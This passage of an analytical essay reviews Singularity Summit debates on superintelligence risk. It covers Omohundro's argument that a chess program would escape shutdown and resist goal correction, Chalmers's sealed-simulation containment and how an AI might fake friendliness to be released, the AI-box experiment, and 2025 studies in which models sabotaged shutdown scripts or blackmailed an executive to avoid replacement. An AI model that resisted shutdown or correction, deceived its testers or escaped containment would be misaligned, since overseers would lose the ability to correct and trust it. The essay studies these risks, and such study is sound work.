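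Gradual change does not guarantee that values survive, either. Bostrom (2007), in *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed*, had warned the first summit that people who modify themselves unwisely could end up somewhere they would never have chosen, even though "each little step might have seemed attractive". The warning applies to anyone who relies on small steps to keep a merged person human, though Bostrom was not replying to Kurzweil.

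Kurzweil could have answered some of this at the end of the 2007 summit, in a dialogue with Yudkowsky, Hughes and Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. Bailey reported Kurzweil's forecasts and his reply to Norvig but no exchange about values, so it is unclear from his report whether the others pressed Kurzweil on the merger. Yudkowsky's and Hughes's earlier talks show where they differed from him.

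Hughes was the closer of the two to Kurzweil. According to the abstract on the website of IEET, the institute he directed, Hughes also wanted people to enhance their minds aggressively, but his reason was to give them "a competitive chance against machine minds". He therefore expected machine minds to exist apart from enhanced people, and possibly to fight them. Because those minds would have a "radically different architecture and origins", he thought developers would have to deliberately design software that could recognise human feelings and perhaps empathise with them. That work would be unnecessary if Kurzweil was right, but Yudkowsky had based his whole research programme on the belief that somebody had to do it.

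Kurzweil has not changed his mind. In a later talk that LifeArchitect reproduces in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that the lines between technology and people were beginning to blur and that computers would soon fit inside a blood cell, which is how he expects us to merge with them fully. He may turn out to be right that we will merge with machines, but the order of events matters to his argument, and so far capable AI has come first. As of October 2026, the most capable AI systems run in data centres, and people use them through screens.

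### Would wisdom come with intelligence?

The philosopher Max More gave a talk at the 2006 summit subtitled "Will Superintelligence come with Superwisdom?" MIRI lists a recording of it but no transcript. The organisers' programme, as quoted by Science and Reason, implied that the answer was yes, because it included "general wisdom" in its definition of superintelligence.

A definition that includes wisdom can't settle whether a machine would be benign. A machine that surpassed every scientist and general but had no wisdom would not be a superintelligence under the programme's definition, but it would be just as dangerous. More seems to have thought of wisdom and intellect as separate. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), a conversation four years before the summit, he said that his interest in improving people began when he saw how limited they are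 "in their wisdom, in their intellectual and emotional development".

There is a serious case for answering yes. Much cruelty rests on mistakes. People burned witches because they believed that witches caused illness, and slave owners told themselves that slaves were happy. A mind that made no such mistakes would have fewer excuses for cruelty. In 2007 Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine what values the ancient Greeks would have put into an AI, and Bailey concluded that such machines would have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights. Yudkowsky was warning against fixing today's values for ever, but his example also shows that people's morals can improve when they think for longer.

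The Greeks and their successors had some concern for other people from the start. Learning that slaves suffer changes the behaviour of someone who already dislikes suffering. A machine that is indifferent to suffering just learns another fact, which it may use to predict what slaves will do. So intelligence can correct the beliefs a mind relies on when it applies its values, but it is much less clear that intelligence can supply the values.

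Peter Voss's reasons for optimism were more practical. He asked the 2007 audience to imagine AIs equivalent to 100,000 scientists with doctorates, working on ageing 24 hours a day. He expected AIs to make products cheaper and safer and to eliminate poverty in developing countries. He thought everyone might also have an AI assistant that gave good moral advice. Bailey worried that he might not be able to ignore the suggestions of an assistant so much smarter than himself.

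Kurzweil also appealed to benefits. According to The New Atlantis, he told the 2009 summit that if everything was going to hell, genetics, nanotechnology and robotics "will save us". These hopes are good reasons to want a helpful superintelligence, but the only reason to expect that it will be helpful is that people usually get more or less the machines they try to build.

J. Storrs Hall told the 2007 audience, in a comparison he credited to Robin Hanson, that we already live with superhuman psychopaths, namely modern corporations, and we are not all dead. Outside auditors are part of the reason, and Hall wanted AI systems to be open to inspection too. The comparison shows that an agent doesn't need to love people to live among them. But a superintelligence wouldn't have the limits of corporations, which consist of people, who can refuse an order or resign, and who work no faster than the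 auditors do.

### Omohundro and the chess program

Voss shared his panel with Steve Omohundro, who thought machines with ordinary purposes could be dangerous. Only audio of the panel survives, but Omohundro had made his full case in the talk before it.

Omohundro began with the rational agent of economics. Such an agent has a utility function, which scores possible futures by how much it prefers them, and a set of beliefs about how likely each future is. It chooses the action with the highest expected score. Economists have found that this model describes people rather badly, but Omohundro argued that it would describe self-improving machines much better, whatever methods engineers used to build the first version.

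His reason was that irrational preferences waste resources. For example, a man who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive from Palo Alto to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto. If each drive costs $10, he has spent $30 to return to where he started, and he will keep repeating the loop until his money runs out.

Omohundro called faults like this vulnerabilities, because they use up resources and bring the agent nothing. Other vulnerabilities involve risk. For example, someone with inconsistent beliefs about probability will accept a set of bets that loses money overall wherever the roulette wheel stops. Omohundro presented a theorem that an agent with none of these faults must behave like the rational agent of economics.

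Animals keep many faults that evolution has had no chance to remove. When Omohundro was young, a male bird mistook its reflection in the bumper of his family's car for a rival and attacked it for hours, returning every day for a month. The bird's ancestors had never encountered shiny bumpers. A self-improving machine could look for such faults in advance, and it would have an incentive to correct them because they waste resources that could serve its goals.

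Omohundro then asked what such an agent would do. More space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal, and from this he derived four drives:

| Drive | Why it helps with almost any goal | Omohundro's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Less waste leaves more for the goal | Compressing data, forgetting useless memories, building itself from atomically precise parts |
| Self-preservation | A machine that no longer runs can't pursue its goal | Making copies of its utility function and locking them away |
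| Acquisition | More resources achieve more | Building fusion reactors, exploring space |
| Creativity | New methods may work better than old ones | Inventing things, and perhaps producing music, love and poetry |

Omohundro's main example was a program whose utility is the total number of chess games it wins. Suppose that it wins five games a day and that its programmer plans to switch it off tonight. If it does nothing, it will win no games after that. Copying itself to another computer would take as long as winning one game, but would let it play for another ten years and win 18,250 more. Even if the attempt has only one chance in a thousand of succeeding, it offers about 18 expected wins in exchange for the one given up. The program therefore tries to escape. In Omohundro's words, "the damn thing is trying to protect itself", even though its programmer never mentioned survival and may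 not have known that escape was possible.

The same calculation applies if the programmer tries to correct the goal. With a goal other than winning at chess, the program would win fewer games, so the change is bad by its current goal. The program therefore has a reason to resist the correction, even though it would have no reason to reverse it afterward. This is the most worrying part of the argument, because engineers normally rely on fixing their mistakes after they find them.

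Omohundro called them drives because they resemble human drives, which people can overrule. A designer can give a machine explicit goals that conflict with a drive, but obeying them puts the machine at a disadvantage, and it will follow the drive wherever those goals don't apply. He thought the first three drives could produce a machine that looked to people like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath", but he said people could choose the machine's utility function, and he hoped they would put their highest values into it.

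### Salamon's four claims

Omohundro's argument concerns what a machine would try to do. In 2006, Yudkowsky had addressed the separate question of how much it could achieve. He said we underrate intelligence in everyday life because the only minds we deal with are human. According to Documenting the Coming Singularity's *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007), he asked the audience to replace their mental scale from dull people to clever ones with one from the simplest living things to humanity. On the wider scale, all humans are close together, and a machine could be much further above them than a genius is above a fool.

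Three years later Salamon, in *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, brought the two ideas together. The transcript is rough, but the notes of Wood (2009), in *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, agree with it on her four claims:

1. Intelligence can radically transform the world.
2. An intelligence explosion may be sudden.
3. An uncontrolled intelligence explosion would kill us and destroy practically everything we care about.
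4. A controlled intelligence explosion could save us.

Salamon supported her first claim by comparing intelligence to Archimedes's lever. Whatever an agent wants, the world is unlikely to be arranged in the best possible way for it, and a smarter agent will find more ways to rearrange it. People went from stone tools to Starbucks this way. A machine could start without a body. If it controlled only the picture on a screen, it might persuade a viewer to act as its arms and legs. Salamon reminded the audience what their boyfriends and girlfriends could persuade them to do.

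Her case for a sudden explosion relied on differences in speed. Evolution took millions of years to do what culture then did in thousands or less. A neuron can fire about every five milliseconds, and a transistor is far faster. Once one digital mind exists, making a second requires only copying the software. If it ran on an ordinary computer, there were already billions of machines for it to use. She was right to say "may" rather than "will", since she didn't know how much hardware the first such mind would need.

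Salamon argued for the third and much stronger claim, that a powerful AI would rearrange its surroundings to suit its goals, and that most ways of rearranging people, or the environment they depend on, would kill them even if the AI did not hate anyone. Fox reported that Salamon expected people and AI to compete for resources, and that she thought giving both the same goals would require even more care than looking after nuclear weapons.

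Salamon considered several hopes that the AI would spare us anyway. One was that it would want us as trading partners. She compared us to an Apple IIe, an old home computer that still works, though most owners would rather have the metal and the desk space. Even if the AI wanted trading partners, she argued, it could probably make better ones out of our atoms.

An economist might object that trade can benefit both sides even when one side is better at everything, but this does not protect the weaker side if the stronger one gains more by taking its property. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 1,000 chips or grow 100 kilograms of wheat, while a farmer can grow 10 kilograms. The AI gives up 10 chips for each kilogram it grows, so it should buy the farmer's wheat for anything less than that, and the farmer earns a living. But if the AI covered his field with solar panels, the extra power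 might let it design 500 more chips an hour. His wheat is worth at most 100 chips an hour to the AI, so it would gain more by taking the field if it could do so without paying.

Omohundro had described how a weak system might protect itself from a stronger one. It could scramble its stored energy in a way only it could reverse, and destroy the key if the stronger system attacked. The stronger system would then gain more from trade than from conquest. He also thought that machines would want something like constitutional protection for property, because it would help them survive. Both arrangements could keep the peace between machines, but people can't scramble the atoms in their bodies, so they would depend on the machines' laws covering them too.

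Some also hoped that an AI would ignore us as we ignore ants and bacteria. Salamon replied that people have left fewer things alone as they have learned better uses for them. This is true on the whole, though rich countries set land aside for wildlife because enough of their citizens like wildlife. That exception also depends on values.

To show how much values can vary, she pointed out that people find fruit delicious and dung beetles feel the same about dung. (Wood wrote in the notes that the beetles find it "yukky", which doesn't fit her argument.) A beetle couldn't learn from chemistry that it was wrong, because its taste comes from its receptors. She thought that curiosity, play and love depend on our design in the same way, and that a different mind would be no more likely to share them than aliens would be to share our language. She took little comfort in the possibility that an AI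 might absorb our culture, since it could later scrap that culture as programmers scrap badly organised code.

Salamon herself qualified the third claim, applying it to practically any intelligence "that isn't specifically designed not to" destroy us. Her argument gives good reason to fear a mind with goals picked at random. Whether it applies to a mind whose goals were picked by engineers with their customers and children in mind depends on how well those engineers can specify what they want.

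Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, worked on that problem. In his 2012 talk, "The Singularity, Promise and Peril", he warned that people who predict what machines can't do will end up "on the wrong side of history" (quoted in 33rd Square, *Luke Muehlhauser Discusses The Singularity And Super-Human AI*, 2012). That warning concerns ability, and a machine can be very able without being dangerous. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), a chapter he co-wrote that year, argued the other half of the case, that human values are complex and difficult to specify.

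They asked readers to imagine an all-powerful genie that will enforce any moral principle they give it, to the letter. If someone tells it to maximise pleasure, it might replace humanity with vast numbers of tiny digital minds, each repeating one pleasant experience. Most people would be horrified, including many who had thought pleasure was what mattered. So a machine could be dangerous even if its makers had good intentions and it did exactly what they said.

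In his 2006 talk, Bostrom relied on a weaker claim than Salamon's. He defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and listed "badly programmed superintelligence" alongside nuclear war and nanotechnological weapons. He did not argue that superintelligence would be hostile by default, but said that even a 1 or 2 percent chance of disaster would deserve serious attention when the whole future of humanity was at stake.

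Bostrom cited three estimates of the total risk from all causes. The philosopher John Leslie put it at 30 percent over the next 500 years, the astronomer Martin Rees at 50 percent over the next 100, and Bostrom himself at 25 percent. He admitted that the numbers were more or less arbitrary, and that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it.

He also gave a reason not to trust our lack of concern. Researchers had asked people what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If a hundred times as many birds made no significant difference to the offers, people could easily feel the same about the end of humanity as about a much smaller disaster.

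### From "almost any goal" to the machines people build

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs in the world, does not resist being closed. It examines positions on a board, and nothing in its code represents the computer it runs on or the person at the keyboard. Unlike Stockfish, Omohundro's program needs a model of the world that includes its own off switch, a way to act on that world, and a goal that concerns future games. If the program's goal were only to win the current game, it would have a reason to resist being turned off only until that game ended.

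The theorem about rational agents doesn't supply these things. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a 2018 essay that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can score whole histories and not just outcomes. If the driver in the Bay Area enjoys driving in circles, for example, he is spending his $30 sensibly. Omohundro's example works because it assumes the man cares only about which city he is in. A machine that wastes nothing need not have a goal that takes a lot of resources, so Omohundro's argument also depends on engineers giving machines large, long-term goals. They may well do so, because an AI that can run a business for years is worth more than one that can play a single game.

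The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the step from "almost any goal" mathematically in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagined an agent with randomly chosen desires and asked which choices were more likely to be rational. He found some bias towards choices that left less to chance, preserved the agent's desires, or kept more choices open later. He found none towards the other items on Bostrom's 2014 list, which closely resembles Omohundro's. Gallow concluded that these biases at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe. The bias towards preserving desires is still troublesome, because it would make the chess program resist correction.

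Ben Goertzel, the institute's former director of research, attacked the same step in a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He thought a mind picked at random might well be hostile, but argued that nobody building an AGI picks one at random. He also complained that the institute had never written out its argument rigorously. His first point is correct, but it doesn't settle the question Muehlhauser and Helm raised, which is whether engineers who try to build something kind will succeed.

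A more popular objection, that machines have no urge to survive because they didn't evolve, misses Omohundro's argument. The chess program has no such urge, and it protects itself only because it can't win games when it isn't running. Steven Pinker, who spoke at the 2012 summit, made a version of the objection in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), where he accused people who fear AI of imagining machines with the psychology of an alpha male.

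By 2025 researchers could run something like the chess example on real systems. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of the non-profit Palisade Research, describes experiments in which language models were given simple maths problems to solve on a computer they controlled by typing commands. Partway through, a notice announced that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. Some models rewrote the shutdown script so that it did nothing, and carried on with the maths. In an early round, OpenAI's o3 did this in 7 of 100 runs, although it had been told to allow the shutdown.

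The team then ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Results varied greatly with the model and the wording. Under some conditions, one model interfered with the shutdown in 97 percent of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. Strangely, models were less likely to follow that instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

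Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the same set-up in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) and came to the milder conclusion that conflicting instructions explained the resistance to shutdown better than a wish to survive. In its written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the maths as its main job and the shutdown as an obstacle. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini, o3 and another OpenAI model stopped resisting.

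DeepMind was probably right about the cause, but that is less reassuring than it sounds. Omohundro had said that a machine would resist being stopped because it had a job to finish, not because it valued survival for its own sake, and Gemini's reasoning fit that description. He had also said that an explicit goal could override the drive, and a clearer instruction did. Neither his argument nor DeepMind's explanation accounts very well for the 97 percent.

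Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested for a nastier form of resistance, blackmail. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the company's new direction conflicted with the model's assigned goal, and the model read that an executive who was having an affair was about to replace it. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

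The researchers had built the scenario so that blackmail was the obvious way out, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those in which it wrote that it thought it was in a test. This suggests that the models weren't only playing along with a story, but it isn't conclusive, since the runs in which Claude noticed the test may have differed in other ways.

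Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025), several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticised this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared it to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes, neglected control conditions and attributed human intentions to the animals. Some of the criticism applies here. A model trained on many stories about computers that resist being shut down may resist because the prompt resembles one of those stories. That would be imitation rather than a calculation like the chess program's. The shutdown experiments are harder to dismiss than the blackmail ones because they involve many trials, varied wording and arithmetic problems instead of a dramatic scenario.

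If Omohundro's argument applied fully to these models, they would resist nearly every time they could, however the prompt was worded. They don't, so they are not the rational agents his theorem describes, or not yet. But the results count more heavily against the optimists. Anyone who expects machines to be benign by default should expect no sabotage or blackmail, even from models that nobody had trained to behave. Some of these models rewrote the shutdown script even though their developers had worked hard to make them obedient and harmless.

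### Why the pessimists wanted one too

The people who gave these warnings did not ask humanity to forgo superintelligence. According to Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010*, Michael Vassar offered that year's audience two possibilities: robots would kill them and everyone they loved, or they would live forever.

Yudkowsky spoke that year on "Simplified humanism and positive futurism". The title echoes his 2007 essay *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism*, which argues that life is good and death is bad at any age. If it is right to pull a child off the railway tracks and to cure a sick man of 45, he wrote, it is right to do the same for someone of 95 or 120. In another 2007 text, he called the intelligence explosion probably "the single most important issue in the world", because the next few decades could determine the future of intelligent life. He had told the first summit that this generation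 had a responsibility to "shape" the explosion, but did not mention preventing it.

Salamon's fourth claim was more hopeful than her grim third. She didn't think people could steer an intelligence explosion once it had started, any more than they could steer an atomic bomb while it was going off, so they would have to choose the right kind of mind beforehand. She compared the task to building a bridge, because an engineer only has to predict how the bridge he builds will behave, not how every possible bridge would. A well-designed AI wouldn't be fighting its constraints. It would refuse to change its good goals for the same reason you would refuse a pill that would make you want to kill people. This drive to preserve its goals would keep it good, though the same drive makes a badly designed machine hard to correct.

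She also answered people who feared that an AI would freeze humanity in a pleasant but permanent state. She said that if you can regret the loss of an open-ended future, then the frozen one isn't the best future by your values, and an AI that shared those values wouldn't choose it.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk implies something similar, because it covers anything that permanently curtails humanity's potential. One of his categories, "crunches", includes futures in which human life continues but people permanently lose the chance to become something greater. He gave the example of a misguided world government that stops technological progress. By that standard, permanently refusing to build anything smarter than people could also be an existential catastrophe, even if it kept humanity safe.

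## Could people control a superintelligence?

The pessimists thought a superintelligence would be dangerous unless people took special care. That could mean confining the machine until people were sure it was safe, or giving it values that made confinement unnecessary. At the 2009 summit, David Chalmers proposed a way to confine it, and Ray Kurzweil replied that it couldn't work.

### Chalmers's sealed world

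Chalmers began with a version of Good's argument, in which people build an AI as intelligent as themselves and its successors become superintelligent. An audience member who summarised the argument in a blog post, *David Chalmers* (2009), found it plausible but wondered whether anything could be more intelligent than humans at all. It would be a strange coincidence if human intelligence were the maximum possible, since a machine doesn't have to fit through a birth canal or run on about 20 watts, as a human brain does.

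Chalmers wanted the whole process to happen inside a simulation. According to Fox, he proposed planting programs in an artificial environment and repeatedly selecting the smartest, with human intelligence as the proof that evolution can produce intelligence. To keep the environment "leak-proof", researchers would control everything that went in and would not talk to the inhabitants or tell them about our world. Once the inhabitants were as intelligent as people, they would build smarter successors, and the intelligence explosion would take place inside the computer. If the result turned out to be nice, people could let it out.

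The plan is appealing because researchers don't have to write down human values. They only need to recognise good behaviour when they see it. Any failure also stays inside the computer, and an AI that doesn't know people exist can't plot against them.

Kurzweil objected that the researchers would have to look inside to find out whether the AI was friendly. According to Reason, he argued that a mind so much smarter than ours would then become aware of us and manipulate us into releasing it. It could pretend to be friendly until it was out.

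Suppose a new AI is as likely to be bad as good, and a good one always passes the test. If nine out of ten bad ones fail, an AI that passes has a 91 percent chance of being good. If every bad one knows about the test and behaves well, that chance stays at 50 percent however long the researchers watch.

Kurzweil assumed too quickly that inspecting a simulation would reveal the researchers to the programs inside it. Researchers could record a run and study the recording, which sends nothing back into the simulation. But Chalmers's method also requires them to choose which programs survive, and each choice puts information into the simulation. If they delete every population whose members enslave their neighbours, the survivors will descend from populations that kept no slaves, or that kept them where the researchers didn't look. Selection could therefore produce the behaviour Kurzweil feared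 even if no program worked out that it was being watched.

Another objection, from a reader named Martin Budden, was moral. Commenting on *The Leakproof Singularity* (2009), David Wood's post about the talk, he agreed that AI would come through evolution but called the cage, however gilded, "repugnant, arrogant and ill-advised". Chalmers could not easily dismiss this, because he believed that a program with the right organisation would be conscious. By his own theory, the researchers might be imprisoning people and deleting the ones who failed.

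Glenn Derene of Popular Mechanics had a simpler plan, quoted on Andy Ross's page of extracts. If a computer started improving its own intelligence at an accelerating rate, he would unplug it and take a baseball bat to it. That works if the machine is in one place and somebody notices in time. James Hughes had given the 2007 audience a reason to doubt both conditions when he described the Storm worm, a malicious program then spreading across the internet. It had infected more than 50 million computers, as Bailey reported, and it attacked anyone who tried to stop it. Storm had no real intelligence, yet unplugging any one computer would not have stopped it.

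### What survived in the 2010 paper

Chalmers said that the summit invitation had spurred him to think further about these questions. In the resulting paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he gave up much of the position Kurzweil had attacked. He argued that a perfectly sealed world would be pointless because nobody could observe it without letting information out, and that information can affect the observer. He wrote of a superintelligence in a virtual world that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will". He still thought a simulation was a safer place to start than our own world.

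He cited an experiment that Yudkowsky had begun in 2002 to test whether a confined AI could persuade a guard to release it. Yudkowsky played the AI in a text conversation, and a volunteer who was sure he would refuse played the guard. The first two guards let him out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger stakes, winning one and losing two. Five games against volunteers prove little, especially as Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret. But a superintelligence could be more persuasive than a human, and a guard would have to refuse it every time.

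The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the paper, printed a set of replies in 2012. In one of them, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treated the leak-proof singularity as a problem in computer security and proposed a protocol that restricts what a confined AI can say. How safe an answer is depends on the question. If researchers ask for the two prime factors of a 600-digit number, smaller one first, there is only one right answer, which they can check by multiplying and which leaves no room for a hidden message. If they ask for a cure for cancer, the answer may run to a thousand pages that nobody fully understands. The AI therefore becomes harder to contain as its answers become more useful. Yampolskiy claimed only that his protocol might delay the harm.

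Kurzweil's warning has some practical support. In 2026 AI agents well short of superintelligence got out of their developers' test environments. AI models can also behave differently in a test from the way they behave elsewhere, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks. But these systems had learned from human writing and knew a great deal about people before any test began. Nobody has tried Chalmers's experiment on a mind that developed without knowing about people, and the events of 2026 can't show that such a mind would discover its watchers. A change of behaviour in a test also doesn't prove that a model is deliberately pretending, because it may simply be responding to different cues.

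### Hall's conscience

Most of the other proposals relied on the machine's values. They differed in who would supply those values, and when:

| Proposal | What people would have to do | Why it might work | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed simulation (Chalmers) | Judge an AI that doesn't know about them | Failures stay inside the computer | A bad AI behaves well until its release |
| Conscience and open source (Hall) | Teach flexible morals and let outsiders inspect the code | The AI can judge cases that nobody foresaw | Inspectors can't read its motives |
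| Rearing (Adams, Goertzel) | Bring the AI up in a virtual world | Children acquire values this way | It lacks a child's inborn sympathies |
| Humanlike character (David Hanson) | Build compassionate robots in our image | People and robots might come to care for each other | A likeable manner hides other goals |
| Friendly AI (Yudkowsky) | Design stable, good goals in advance | The AI would have no wish to escape | The design is wrong, or comes too late |

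In 2007, J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Beyond AI*, started from Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. In Asimov's stories, a robot may not harm a human, must obey humans unless this would cause harm, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two laws. Hall noted that Asimov wrote the stories to show that the laws were inadequate. Asimov also imagined the laws wired into the robot's circuits, but a real AI would be software that could improve itself and might rewrite any rule it contained.

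Hall's other objection was that lawmakers can't foresee the situations their laws will have to govern. He asked the audience to imagine Hammurabi, who ruled Babylon nearly 4,000 years ago, trying to write laws that covered Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Bailey looked up the Code of Hammurabi and found that it did deal with commercial fraud. Under rule 265, a herdsman who lied about how many animals had been born in the herd had to pay the owner ten times the loss. The rule fits Enron fairly well if someone compares the executives to the herdsmen and the shareholders' money to the herd, but the Code doesn't supply that comparison. Hall wanted machines to have a conscience because a conscience lets people extend old rules to new cases.

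A same-day report, *Revising Asimov's Three Laws* (2007), lists the four laws that Hall proposed instead:

1. A robot shall understand as much as possible, and in particular how ideas evolve, because morals come from evolution.
2. A robot shall be open source.
3. A robot shall be "economically sentient", meaning that it understands the power of economics.
4. A robot shall follow the Boy Scout Law, which requires it to be trustworthy, kind, obedient, thrifty and so on, and shall do a good turn daily.

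(The reporter wrote "mimetic evolution" in the first law and explained it through Aristotle. Hall almost certainly said "memetic", which refers to the way ideas spread and change.)

The fourth law brings back a conflict that Asimov handled better. If an owner orders a robot to frighten a child, it can't be both obedient and kind. Asimov ranked his laws, so it was clear which one his robot should follow, but the Boy Scout Law has no ranking. The robot's conscience would have to decide between obedience and kindness, and the law includes no method for building a conscience.

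Hall relied heavily on the first law. He quoted Socrates as saying that there is no good but knowledge and no evil but ignorance. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book, he argued that people had become morally better as they became smarter, and that AIs without our animal heritage could become better still. If he was wrong about this link, the first law would only make a bad robot more capable.

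He proposed open source as a safeguard against that. He called the auditing that restrains corporations an "open-source motivational system", because money is a corporation's emotion and the accounts show where the money goes. He also predicted that by 2050 management information systems would run most corporations, with "make a profit" as their first law. Bailey's account extends this argument for transparency to governments, which are generally more likely to commit atrocities when they are less transparent.

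Hall's own example, Enron, shows the limits of auditing. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved its accounts for years. An audit helps only if the auditor can understand what he sees and is willing to report it. Modern neural networks are hard to understand because, although the program may be short, the system's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. Researchers can interpret some of these numbers, but nobody can read a network's motives from them as an accountant reads a balance sheet. Publishing the code also lets anyone with worse intentions remove the system's conscience.

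### Bringing up a machine

Hall remarked that people have long known how to give someone a conscience, because they raise children. Sam Adams of IBM and Ben Goertzel wanted to raise a machine as a child, more or less literally. Adams argued that a machine could reach intelligence only by the path people had taken. Before starting the Joshua Blue project, he and his colleagues studied how infants' minds and brains develop. Joshua learned about itself and the virtual world around it. Adams said a learner must balance superstition with forgetfulness. By superstitions he meant false patterns, such as a toddler's belief that his clap turned on the light, and he thought a machine should forget them aggressively.

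Goertzel planned to release AIs as virtual babies and pets into online worlds such as Second Life, where users would enjoy playing with and teaching them. The AIs would have simulated bodies and senses and learn to get along with others. Teaching AIs this way has an advantage over writing rules, because thousands of teachers are less likely to share one programmer's blind spots, and they can correct an AI while it is still weak.

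Upbringing works on children, though, because they are born with brains that are ready for it. In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife took in a baby chimpanzee called Gua and brought her up alongside their infant son. Over nine months Gua learned to use a spoon and to obey spoken requests, but she didn't learn to speak. A chimpanzee's brain is far closer to a child's than any program is.

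Bailey worried about speed, and asked what would happen if an AI baby became superintelligent while it still had the emotional and moral stability of a teenage boy. Human parents stay stronger than their children for well over a decade. But an AI that doubled its speed every month would think 4,096 times faster after a year, which would leave people little time to finish teaching it.

Adams's point about forgetting raises another problem, which Bailey's report doesn't mention. A young AI may learn not to lie because its teachers catch it whenever it does. Once it becomes too clever for them to catch, lying no longer gets it into trouble. If the AI aggressively drops patterns that have become false, it might then drop honesty too.

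David Hanson, who builds robots with expressive faces, gave a talk in 2010 called "Why Characters Are Key to Friendly A.I." MIRI lists only an audio recording, so this account of his argument relies on his IEEE Spectrum essay, as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Will building humanlike robots promote friendly AI?* Humans are "brilliant, beautiful, compassionate, loveable, and capable of love", he wrote, so robot makers should aim to give robots these qualities too. The idea fits Goertzel's, because people are likely to spend more time teaching a machine they like, and a machine that reads faces gets better information about what hurts them.

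But giving a robot a convincing face is a separate engineering problem from making it compassionate, and a much easier one. Hanson's company later built Sophia, a talking robot. Saudi Arabia granted Sophia citizenship in 2017, though the robot's conversation was largely scripted. People readily assume that a robot with a convincing face has a mind. This would make Kurzweil's problem worse, because a guard is more likely to open the door for someone he likes.

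### Friendly AI and the Greeks

Yudkowsky had rejected confinement eight years before Chalmers proposed it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because he thought it would fail in the long run. He also assumed, as a precaution, that nobody could restrain an AI by force. Chalmers's plan breaks the first rule because it relies for safety on the inhabitants being mistaken about where they are.

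Friendly AI was supposed to make restraint unnecessary. It had to keep working at every level of intelligence the machine might reach, without instructions for every situation. To show how, Yudkowsky invented a planet where two factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, and each believes that its own side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would always aim to reduce accidents, and would send cars to whichever side the facts showed was safer.

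The same text helps to answer an argument Stephen Wolfram made at the 2009 summit. According to Fox's report, Wolfram expected AI to emerge from programs that search for new knowledge, and saw no immediate threat because killing people wouldn't help the search. Yudkowsky had described a machine that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and converts the whole solar system into computers to work on it. He pointed out that this example horrifies everybody, including the sceptic who raises it, so people already have whatever it takes to recognise that the machine's behaviour is unfriendly. He thought an AI that fully understood how people recognise this might not need crude prohibitions.

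People's judgement can be wrong, however. Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2007 when he asked the audience about the ancient Greeks. If the Greeks had fixed their values in a powerful machine, it would have defended slavery for ever. The Dexters and Sinisters could settle their quarrel by counting accidents, but evidence of that kind would not have shown a Greek slave owner that a slave's freedom mattered as much as his own.

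Leaving values open to revision has the opposite danger. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined an AI programmed by Archimedes and asked how it could recognise our ethics as progress rather than just change. Such an AI might consider two revisions to its values, freeing the slaves and no longer caring about anyone who thinks slowly. Both depart from what Archimedes taught it. If it refuses all departures, slavery continues, but if it accepts whatever seems right at the time, it may end up with no concern for people at all.

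The proposals at the summits answer this dilemma differently. Asimov's laws fix the AI's values, while Hall's conscience and Goertzel's upbringing leave them open to improvement through experience. Chalmers's test enforces whatever the researchers believe at the time, even though it looks neutral. Ancient Greek researchers using it would have released an AI that approved of slavery and deleted one that wanted to abolish it.

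Yudkowsky wanted to specify how an AI would reach moral conclusions while leaving the conclusions open. A "truly perfect" Friendly AI, he wrote in 2001, would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was, because it would also take into account how they choose between moral beliefs. It would redesign itself if someone later found a better philosophy. He noted that a morality so sensitive to philosophical argument might be more fragile. His plan seems the best of the five on paper, since it is the only one that tries to avoid both dangers. But its designers would also have the hardest task, because they would have to express mathematically a process that philosophers can't agree how to describe.

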